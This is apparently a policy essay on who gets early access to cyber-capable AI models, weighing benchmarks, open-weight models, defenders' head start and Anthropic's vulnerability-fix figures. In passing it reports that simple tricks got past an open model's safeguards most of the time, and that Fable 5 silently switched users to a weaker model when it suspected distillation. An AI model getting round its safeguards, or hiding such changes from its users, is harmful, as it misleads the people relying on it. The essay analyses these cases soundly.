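Vaintrob also worries that a company supplying an agency's AI might use its position to escape that agency's oversight, or shape the model's behavior in ways that officials don't notice. She suggests separating decisions about buying AI from decisions about regulating it.

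Her main remedy is in-house expertise. She wants government to pay technical staff closer to what companies pay, hire them faster and train the employees it already has. These staff can tell whether a product works and what it should cost, and can build some tools themselves. She also wants agencies to keep backup systems, with qualified staff ready to take over if an automated system fails.

Having more than one supplier would reduce dependence further. Vaintrob proposes standard contract terms and security approvals that agencies can reuse from one another, which would make switching easier. But an agency could lose access to two American suppliers at once if the government restricted both. An open-weight model on an agency's own computers would be a safer backup, because no company could withdraw it. Federal purchasing rules may make this harder. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully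 calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a proposed contract clause, partly because it could exclude open-source AI.

Independent testing addresses errors more directly. Vaintrob wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to have enough money and computing power to test models before agencies use them in high-stakes work. She would eventually make such tests mandatory. A benefits office, for example, would want to know how often a model wrongly rejects eligible applicants, which it can't learn from a general benchmark or security certificate.

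These remedies need money and skilled people, which many agencies lack, so applying all of them to every use of AI would probably stop adoption. Vaintrob proposes concentrating safeguards where mistakes would do the most harm and automating as many of them as possible, because agencies tend to drop burdensome rules in a crisis. An office that uses AI to draft memos can manage with one supplier and ordinary care, but one that uses it to decide who receives benefits or to run a water system needs its own tests, a second option and people who can still do the job without it.

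## The case against selective access

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government disagree about who should get the best models first, but they all assume that the choice matters a great deal. Some critics doubt this because they think the restricted models are only slightly better than ones anyone can use, and that most organizations have more urgent security problems. Other critics accept that access matters but object to letting two companies control it.

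### How most break-ins happen

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers get into most networks through ordinary neglect. A company leaves an administration page open to the internet, protects an account with only a password, or fails to install a patch released months ago. Saxe adds that a skilled team can already get into any organization it chooses, as anyone who has paid for a penetration test knows.

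Saxe expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. He argues that attackers are already winning, so they have less reason to change how they work. Defenders also outnumber them, have far more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Saxe would make the strongest cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse. He thinks serious attackers will mostly avoid a monitored service.

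*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that attention to frontier models may leave basic measures undone, such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. It also cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that went after about 30 targets in late 2025 using a commercially available model and custom tools.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar complaint about money, arguing that Washington and the industry pour resources into restricting models while underfunding patching and resilience. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The proposed cut is a good reason to worry about American cyber defense, but it doesn't count for much against selective access, because Anthropic paid for Project Glasswing's credits itself and a government could fund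 CISA properly whether or not Mythos was on general sale. The Stimson Center also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Saxe's evidence has become dated since July, when he cited threat reports in which attackers used AI mainly for reconnaissance and deception. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could attack Firefox by working backward from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Known flaws, which used to threaten mainly people who neglected their updates, can now threaten even those who install every update on the day it arrives.

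### Can cheaper models find the same flaws?

The R Street Institute argues that attackers can already get models that rival Mythos at finding flaws, so restricting it mostly holds back the defenders whom Anthropic didn't select. Part of its evidence is CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the public Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. But in CyberGym, the model receives a description of each flaw and has to trigger a crash, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better at finding flaws that nobody has described.

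R Street also relies on tests by AISLE, the startup that tried small models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight inexpensive models a single function from the FreeBSD operating system that copied network data into a space in memory too small for it. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on a counter getting so large that it wraps around. One model worked it out completely, and another classified the code as secure.

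Fort, who founded AISLE, concludes that the advantage comes from the system around the model, meaning the software and expertise used to choose which code to examine and to check the results. He would rather run a cheap model over all the code than an expensive one over only the parts it predicts are important.

In this test, though, Fort had already done the searching. He showed the models the right function, and for OpenBSD he told them to consider wraparound. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, removed most of that help. It gave three leading public models and two open ones the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, then repeated the test with only the relevant function. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports better results for two of the public models.

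| Test | Input | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The flawed function, with context and hints | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file containing the flaw | GPT-5.4 came closest, partly explaining it in 2 of 8 attempts | No model explained it fully |
| Semgrep, one function | The flawed function | All three leading models recognized it in every attempt | Opus 4.6 explained it fully in 1 of 8 attempts |
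| Vidoc Security | Files, scanned for under $30 each | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced it | Only Opus 4.6 reproduced it |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts, yet Vidoc got the same model to find it. Differences in prompts and tools probably explain the different results, which supports Fort's point that the system around the model matters. But a hospital with no security specialists can't build such a system, so it benefits more from a model that needs less help.

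False alarms are a bigger problem for the cheap models. After a reader pointed out that one of them still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort tested seven models on that code. Only one recognized it as safe every time. The others would have sent maintainers reports of a flaw that no longer existed. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate partly to its skill at building exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

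By August, Semgrep could test Mythos itself. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used 144 confirmed cases of one kind of flaw that lets users open someone else's records, for instance by changing an account number in a web address.

| Model | Share of the 144 flaws found | Share of its reports that were correct | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
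| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.4% | 83.3% | $2.84 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 24.4% | 76.3% | Not given |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | Not given |

Mythos did poorly in this test, but the comparison was not fair. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaws at once, and it scored the results by a different method. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three setups, the share of flaws it found varied by a factor of 6.5. The test is therefore weak evidence about Mythos as a model. It does suggest that a company without early access could search for this kind of flaw at least as well as one using Anthropic's product.

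None of these tests required a model to build a working exploit. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, concludes that the skeptics are right about most cyber skills but wrong about discovering and exploiting new flaws. It cites the security company XBOW, which found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws from source code alone.

Fort accepts that building exploits may require a frontier model but argues that defenders seldom need to build them. That argument helps Anthropic's case more than it hurts it. If defenders can find most flaws with public models, and Mythos stands out mainly for building exploits, then withholding it greatly hinders attackers while doing little harm to defenders. R Street can't easily claim both that public models nearly match Mythos and that defenders without it are in serious trouble.

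R Street also argues that equal access favors the defender. It imagines a bank and an attacker with the same AI system. The bank can scan its own source code continuously, and once it fixes a flaw, the attacker can't exploit it. This is convincing for code the bank writes itself. But for software it buys, the bank has to wait for the vendor's patch, and for open-source libraries, the attacker can read the code too.

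### The case for open models

The break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of open-weight models their best example. According to The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack*, safeguards stopped the company's defenders from using American frontier models to investigate. The team turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* explains that the model ran on Hugging Face's own computers, so no provider could filter the requests, and the logs, which contained stolen passwords, never left the company.

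Akamai, which has joined an alliance of more than 50 companies backing open models for defense, says the incident underscored the need for such models. Red Hat warns that relying on a few closed providers concentrates risk. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June supports that warning, since it cut off defenders along with everyone else.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), published before the break-in, argues more broadly that when a company keeps its code secret, only that company can find and fix the flaws. It adds that secrecy protects the code less as AI gets better at analyzing compiled programs. The paper also recommends that organizations limit what an AI agent may do and require human approval for some steps. It argues that people can supervise an agent properly only if they can see how it works, which is easier with open tools. Hugging Face's business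 depends on people sharing open models, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

Vetted access now addresses part of the problem. Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response, so a team that had joined beforehand would probably not face the same refusals. The team might still have to send stolen passwords to an outside company, which some organizations can't accept. Those organizations have a good reason to want an open model, though not necessarily the most powerful one, since GLM 5.2 could read the logs despite being less capable than Mythos.

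Saxe goes further and wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He fears that democracies will otherwise run much of their infrastructure on models that China indirectly controls. He admits that attackers would benefit too, but considers dependence on China the greater danger.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, give more weight to attackers. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3 and its predecessor, GLM 5.2. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits much as Mythos Preview could, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They agree that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, but once the weights are public, nobody can restrict the model to defenders.

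Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in the early fall that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

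The comparison is also weak because GLM-5.3 appeared in August, after defenders had spent four months using Mythos Preview to search for flaws. An April leak would have reached attackers before defenders had done any of that work. If September was calm, the restricted release may be part of the reason.

### Who gets chosen

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it. Axios pointed out that selective access also lets the two companies make money from their most dangerous models while they consider going public.

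R Street expects selective access to change how security firms spend their money. A startup that needs a company's or an official's approval for access has reason to hire lawyers and lobbyists instead of engineers, and a large firm can afford more of them. Selective access would then protect established firms from competitors, even if nobody intended it to.

The published lists support the complaint that large firms got access first. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were big technology companies, and several were also on OpenAI's first list. Two of them, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, were among the early users of GPT-6 Cyber in November, along with Mozilla, according to *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei welcomes a head start for such companies but worries about the independent maintainers whose code they depend on, who have no corporate security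 budget.

An innocent explanation for the overlap is possible, since fixes to widely used products protect the most people. But in April Anthropic said only that its wider group built or maintained critical software, which is also true of many companies it left out. A rival of Palo Alto Networks could not tell whether Anthropic considered it less important or knew it less well.

The rapid growth of both programs suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI did not mean to reserve access for favored customers. Even a volunteer maintainer can now apply to Anthropic for Mythos. But the delay in widening access hurt some firms. A small penetration-testing company could not apply for direct access to Mythos until six months after the launch, and by then anyone could download GLM-5.3. Unless it had joined OpenAI's program, the company had no early access for nearly all of Mythos Preview's head start.

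Such a company also depends on Anthropic for permission to use skills that the public models already have. Anthropic's safeguards block some attack work on ordinary accounts but allow it for Red Team members. A better public model doesn't help a tester whose requests it refuses. The tester can switch to an open-weight model, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that its abilities would be about half a year out of date. This control over refusals is the best evidence for the kingmaker charge, and it applies even if Mythos isn't far better than everything else.

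### Who defines the danger

The companies that sell restricted models also decide which abilities are too dangerous to sell freely. The first version of Fable 5 shows how commercial interests can affect those decisions. It notified users when it sent a dangerous request to a weaker model. But the Stimson Center reports that it switched models without notice when its safeguards flagged possible distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. AI researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible.

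Anthropic had a safety reason to prevent copying, because a copy might lack the safeguards. It also had an obvious business reason, and users could not tell how much each reason counted. This was capture on a small scale, because a rule meant to protect the public also protected the company that wrote it, and for two days nobody outside the company could see it being applied.

Outsiders check some of the claims. The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview, and its American counterpart has assessed GLM-5.3. The skeptics also have interests at stake. AISLE and Semgrep both sell tools that look better if Mythos looks ordinary. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* points out that Bruce Schneier, who dismissed Mythos as marketing hype and cited AISLE's research, advises AISLE.

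Anthropic's best reply is that somebody had to choose who got access while its safeguards were too weak for a general release. That justifies a temporary restriction, but it isn't a reason for the seller to keep choosing alone.

### Aspen Digital's five questions

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, has published a proposal by four Comcast employees for public rules on early access. They accept that not everyone can have the strongest models at once, but don't want individual companies to decide who gets them. They cite as a precedent how the security industry learned to handle vulnerability reports. In the early years, some researchers published flaws immediately, some vendors denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result. Shared rules then made the process predictable without making the flaws public.

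Critics see three risks in letting companies decide privately who gets early access. No company knows all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on, so it will miss entire sectors. Firms that are left out won't know why, and will stop trusting the process. And releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them can slow security down. Glasswing had to add power, water and communications organizations in June, which bore out the first concern.

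The proposal sets out five questions that any program should answer publicly. Anthropic's three-tier program answers some of them.

| Question | What Aspen Digital wants | What Anthropic's program provides |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Public criteria based on risk, and a transparent application process | Mostly answered. Anthropic publishes its requirements, but they concern an applicant's work and credentials more than the harm an attack on it would cause |
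| What are the expectations of participants? | Secure handling, structured testing, and sharing lessons with others | Partly answered. The rules on accounts, staff and data are detailed. Glasswing's partners also agreed to share lessons, but it is less clear what new members owe one another |
| How is access sequenced and scaled? | Phases that let repairs begin before the capability spreads | Partly answered. The tiers settle what each member may do, but not when each tier will get the next model |
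| Who convenes and coordinates? | An established public-private body, working across sectors | Anthropic runs the program itself, and reviews the highest tier's applications with the US government |
| Who defines the rules? | Explicit terms, thresholds for misuse, and penalties set in advance | Anthropic writes and enforces them. Many are explicit, including what happens to a customer that exceeds its user limit |

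Applicants can therefore find out what Anthropic wants, which was much harder in April, but they have less protection if Anthropic gets the decision wrong. RUSI asks what recourse people have if they are denied access, and a second application to Anthropic offers little.

Letting a public-private body decide who gets early access could replace one kind of capture with another. Aspen Digital suggests the National Security and Telecommunications Advisory Committee and the coordinating councils for each infrastructure sector. Two of the proposal's authors hold leadership roles in the communications council, and one of them has also led a working group for the advisory committee. Rules that favor companies whose failure would harm the country would benefit Comcast and put a small security startup at a disadvantage. BSA, a software industry group, similarly wants a phased rollout involving organizations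 with "proven records of stewardship, capability, and impact", which a new firm can't have.

A shared framework would also take time. The industry developed its disclosure rules over many years, while a restricted model may be unusual for only a few months. Aspen Digital says its plan needs no licensing system, but people would still have to agree on the criteria and pay for the extra oversight and repairs, and it suggests governments may need to help fund these. An outside appeals panel would be quicker to set up. Anthropic and OpenAI could each appoint one before releasing their next restricted models, and exclude anyone who works for a current member or a competitor of the applicant.

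## How long defenders stay ahead

Early access helps only while attackers lack comparable models, and defenders can't put all of that time to use. They have to get access to the model, find flaws, repair them and install the repairs, and a flaw stays dangerous until they finish the last step. The useful head start is what remains:

useful head start = time until attackers have a comparable model − (access + finding + repair + installation)

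Defenders' lead with Mythos Preview began at its launch on April 7, 2026. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or about 8 to 14 months after the launch. The table uses the same dates for when attackers will have such models. It allows one month to find and confirm a flaw and three months to repair it, in line with the customary 90-day disclosure deadline. It also allows two months to install the repair, which is an assumption. A browser that updates itself may need only days, while a hospital that has to schedule downtime may need much longer.

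| Defender | Months to get access | Finding, repair and installation | Total | Head start if attackers catch up after 8 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partner in April | 0 | 6 | 6 | +2 | +8 |
| Organization chosen in June that takes a month to meet the security requirements | 3 | 6 | 9 | −1 | +5 |
| Small firm admitted in October | 6 | 6 | 12 | −4 | +2 |

If attackers catch up after eight months, a launch partner loses its head start when its users take more than four months to install an update. From January, Anthropic will set a 30-day deadline for vendors to repair the more severe flaws. If vendors repaired flaws that quickly, the head start in every row would be two months longer.

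Organizations outside the program also benefit from a launch partner's head start if they run its software, but they still have to install the update. A hospital that takes six months to install it would finish ten months after the launch, which is two months too late in the early case.

Installation may also slow down as defenders find more flaws. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" because AI is uncovering long-hidden flaws in quick succession. If a hospital can install 20 updates a month and 60 arrive at once, installing them all takes three months. During that time, attackers can work backward from the published patches to find the flaws they fix.

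A repair can still be useful after a negative result, because attackers with a comparable model have to find that particular flaw and use it before the update is in place.

### When other models caught up

Open-weight models matter more to this calculation than rivals' closed models, whose safeguards attackers would first have to get around.

Closed models caught up quickly. In April, the month Mythos Preview launched, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made one of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, but it was still well behind at building exploits.

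By late July, that difference had disappeared too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that four public closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best in six or seven of ten attempts. The leading American models also reached the top level of ExploitBench on 20 of its 41 flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. These figures may include Anthropic's Fable 5, and the testers had turned off the safeguards that public users face. Still, less than four months after its launch, Mythos Preview's skills were no longer unusual among closed models.

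Open-weight models took longer:

| Open-weight model | Date in 2026 | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Averaged 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones |
| Kimi K3 | July | Averaged 17 steps and finished once in 10 attempts, but reached the top level of ExploitBench on no flaws |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Built complete exploits much as Mythos Preview could, according to Anthropic's researchers |
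| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October, with weights in November | Performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks |

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, reports the Kimi K3 results. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the open model with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. AISI used networks with stronger security than its earlier ones, so the result does not directly show a match on The Last Ones. It is good evidence that an open model had reached this class, because Mythos 5 represented the best closed models of June.

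Attackers therefore got a comparable model between four and seven months after April 7. The estimate is four months if the test is building exploits and seven if it is carrying out a whole attack. Both dates are earlier than the range implied by Anthropic's estimate. If attackers took seven months, the launch partner in the table has one month to spare and the organization chosen in June is two months late. If they took four, even the launch partner is two months late.

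In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The December results suggest that the narrower gap has broadly held since. But models improve a great deal in four to seven months. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that far behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best model can.

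Attackers may accept a weaker model if it is cheap enough. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model made less progress through The Last Ones, but an attacker could try it against about 70 targets for the price of one attempt with Opus.

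A single developer can't extend the head start much by holding back hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% three months earlier. DeepSeek's latest open model scored 85.7%, so an attacker could use that instead.

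### Leaks and copying

The Next Web reported that a small group of unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private chat channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access two weeks later. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

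If the group had been hostile, defenders would have had no head start against it. But the reports describe people using the model on someone else's systems rather than copying it. Anthropic could in principle monitor such users and cut them off, although nobody did for two weeks. If someone steals the model's weights, the developer can't monitor users or cut them off, and the thief can pass the model to others.

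Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In July, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to train Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but much worse at exploits. Fable's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied its answers would get few examples of that work.

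If this is right, safeguards on a public model protect defenders' head start as well as prevent direct misuse. This protection didn't last long in this case, since K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Mythos 5 by the time Moonshot published its weights in November.

### What attackers did with AI

Late in the year, the attacks that worried the NCSC relied on AI skills well below Mythos Preview's. In November, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software made for authorized security testing, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They ran it on cheap open models or on commercial models they bought access to from illegal resellers.

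The agents tried to break into many of an organization's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some services went down. In other cases, attackers gained a foothold from which their agents, or sometimes people, could go further, according to the NCSC's account in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). The software the NCSC was seeing most often was reportedly behind an October compromise of the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

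The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and the agents had only tools that a typical attacker would have. The changes were in speed, persistence and cost. An exposed password or an unprotected connection between two programs might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. The agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect for now, though future versions may be stealthier. Earlier in November, Whitehouse called this kind of attack "the new normal" for background activity on the internet.

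The NCSC had similarly forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The agency also thinks good basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. For these attacks, the months between Mythos Preview and its open-weight equivalents mattered little, because defenders already knew how to fix the weaknesses but many hadn't. This supports the critics who say most organizations have more urgent problems than access to the best model.

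The account is also evidence against Nathan Lambert's impression that little changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out in August, because AI-assisted attacks rose from September onward. GLM-5.3 may not have caused the rise, since older open models could probably exploit many of the same weaknesses.

The NCSC's account also doesn't show that attackers have no use for newly discovered flaws, since it covers only attacks that organizations had noticed and reported. A state that used an unknown flaw to spy quietly on a ministry would be much less likely to appear in it, and early access to Mythos was most likely to hinder this kind of attacker.

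### Does AI favor attack or defense?

If AI favored defense in the long run, a head start would only have to protect defenders through a dangerous period. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave a reason to expect this long-run advantage. They used simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to study the effect of both sides investing more. In both models, additional investment helps attackers when investment levels are low and defenders once they are high enough.

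A simplified example shows why this can happen with software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently with equal skill. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed.

- If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers find 10 and defenders already know about 1 of them, so attackers can use 9.
- If each side finds 50%, attackers find 50 and can use 25.
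- If each side finds 90%, attackers find 90 and can again use only 9.

If attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of N flaws, attackers can use the N × p × (1 − p) flaws that they find and defenders miss. This number is largest when p is one half, so better AI would increase it at first and reduce it later, even if both sides had the same models throughout.

A head start improves the defenders' position. If each side independently finds 30% of the flaws and defenders fix the ones they find, attackers can use 21% of the total. If a better model lets defenders find 70% while attackers still find 30%, attackers can use 9%. The benefit is larger if models tend to find the same flaws, because defenders who search first will already have found most of what attackers find later.

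This example wrongly counts a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. If defenders find 90 flaws but users install fixes for only 30, attackers who find 90 can still use about 63 of them.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is a single answer. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might affect each. He concludes that AI will strengthen some advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He thinks asking how to shift the balance toward defense is more useful than settling which side is ahead.

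Several items on Lohn's lists fit the events of 2026. Defenders can observe their own networks, which helps when attacking agents are noisy. Defenders also outnumber attackers, so cheap AI could add more labor to defense than to attack overall. But defense involves more bureaucracy, and AI doesn't necessarily shorten a hospital's process for approving downtime. Defense also has to be reliable. An attacker whose agent fails can try another target, but a hospital's defensive agent that mistakenly shuts down a ward's computers causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

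The NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term, mainly because of reliability. In July, according to Futurescot, it set out a plan for some AI agents to find weaknesses in an organization's systems and others to detect and contain attacks at machine speed. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, has since warned that ideas for autonomous defense are not yet mature enough to rely on.

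How long defenders stay ahead may also vary among them. Lohn distinguishes large organizations, which can pay skilled teams to watch their networks around the clock, from small ones that can't. A bank with such a team could become safer as AI improves while a small clinic becomes less safe, even if both run the same software and face the same attackers.

### Why a short head start can still matter

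If a program has a limited number of flaws, each installed fix permanently reduces the number attackers can use, so even a two-month head start can do lasting good. But if new code keeps adding flaws, these replace some of the ones defenders fixed, and the benefit shrinks.

Suppose a group of programs has 1,000 flaws that a model can find, and defenders write and install fixes for 200 a month. Each flaw that stays open for one month after attackers get the model counts as one flaw-month of exposure. The table compares the exposure if attackers get the model on the same day as defenders with the exposure if they get it two months later.

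| New flaws added each month | Flaw-months with no head start | Flaw-months with a two-month head start | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 900 | 64% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 36% |
| 200 | No end, with 1,000 flaws open at any time | The same | None |

If defenders start with 1,000 flaws and fix 200 a month, a two-month head start means attackers find 600 flaws instead of 1,000, provided no new ones appear. Defenders then fix the rest within three months of the attackers' arrival instead of five. With fewer flaws left open for less time, the two months can cut exposure by more than half. If 200 new flaws appear each month, defenders only keep pace, and attackers find 1,000 flaws whenever they arrive.

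Real software is probably somewhere between these cases. Much of it is old code whose flaws have accumulated over decades, and defenders can steadily reduce that backlog. But developers also keep adding features. They can limit new flaws by checking code with AI before they release it, as Anthropic says many of Glasswing's partners now do. These checks remain useful after attackers catch up, as long as the developer's model is about as good as the attackers'.

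A stronger model can also find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so its arrival adds to the backlog even if nobody changes the code. Stronger models are arriving quickly. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a simulated company network with better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

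GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model ran with its cyber safeguards off and faced no security team, and a setup error made its task easier, so a real company would probably be harder to break into. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, which suggests that defenders with the newest closed models are ahead again.

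If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, then by the first half of 2027 attackers could have one that matches Astra. Defenders who fixed flaws in their software with Mythos Preview will have to search it again and get the new fixes installed before then.

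## Whether early access leads to fixed software

Most repairs that result from early access happen inside companies that don't publish them. Repairs to open-source software are easier to track because Anthropic keeps a public count of the suspected flaws its models find there and what happens to them. Anthropic published the first figures on May 22, 2026, about six weeks after it launched Mythos Preview. The latest figures on its dashboard are from November 2.

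| Stage | May 22, serious flaws only | May 22, all severities | November 2, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 14% | 6% | 12% |
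| Patched, as a share of those suspected | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in Anthropic's May dashboard to 12% in the last column, both of which cover every severity. The first column's 14% leaves out medium and low-severity flaws, which maintainers have less reason to fix quickly, so the drop from 14% to 12% doesn't show that maintainers were falling behind.

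Even this comparison is rough, because many of the reports in May were only weeks old and maintainers customarily get 90 days to release a patch. Before the November update, Anthropic also stopped counting reports that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn, which makes the later share look better. A fairer measure would be the share of one month's reports that had a patch 90 days later.

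The number of reported flaws without a patch, which is easier to interpret, tripled between the two dates, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Total reported flaws rose by 3,491, while total patches rose by 532.

Anthropic also has a backlog of findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to validate them, and by November people had checked only 17%. Reporting confirmed findings is another source of delay. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through the firms' review. The other 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without an independent check. Some of the remaining confirmed findings were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it hasn't reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

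In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, and 86% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

### The dispute over the count

The harshest reading of these figures comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, which looks to him like "a staggering failure". He also traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 by then. He knows of only two of the 442 that attackers have exploited.

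KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found them accurate, but disagreed with how VulnCheck interpreted some of them. Anthropic also keeps a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report, with 217 marked "fixed". The dashboard's count of 629 includes every reported flaw that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report.

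VulnCheck claims that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 findings, but the figure of 15 also depends on which of Anthropic's two public records is used. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noted that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September. By that count, the increase was 208. Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion, since the two records differ by a factor of almost three.

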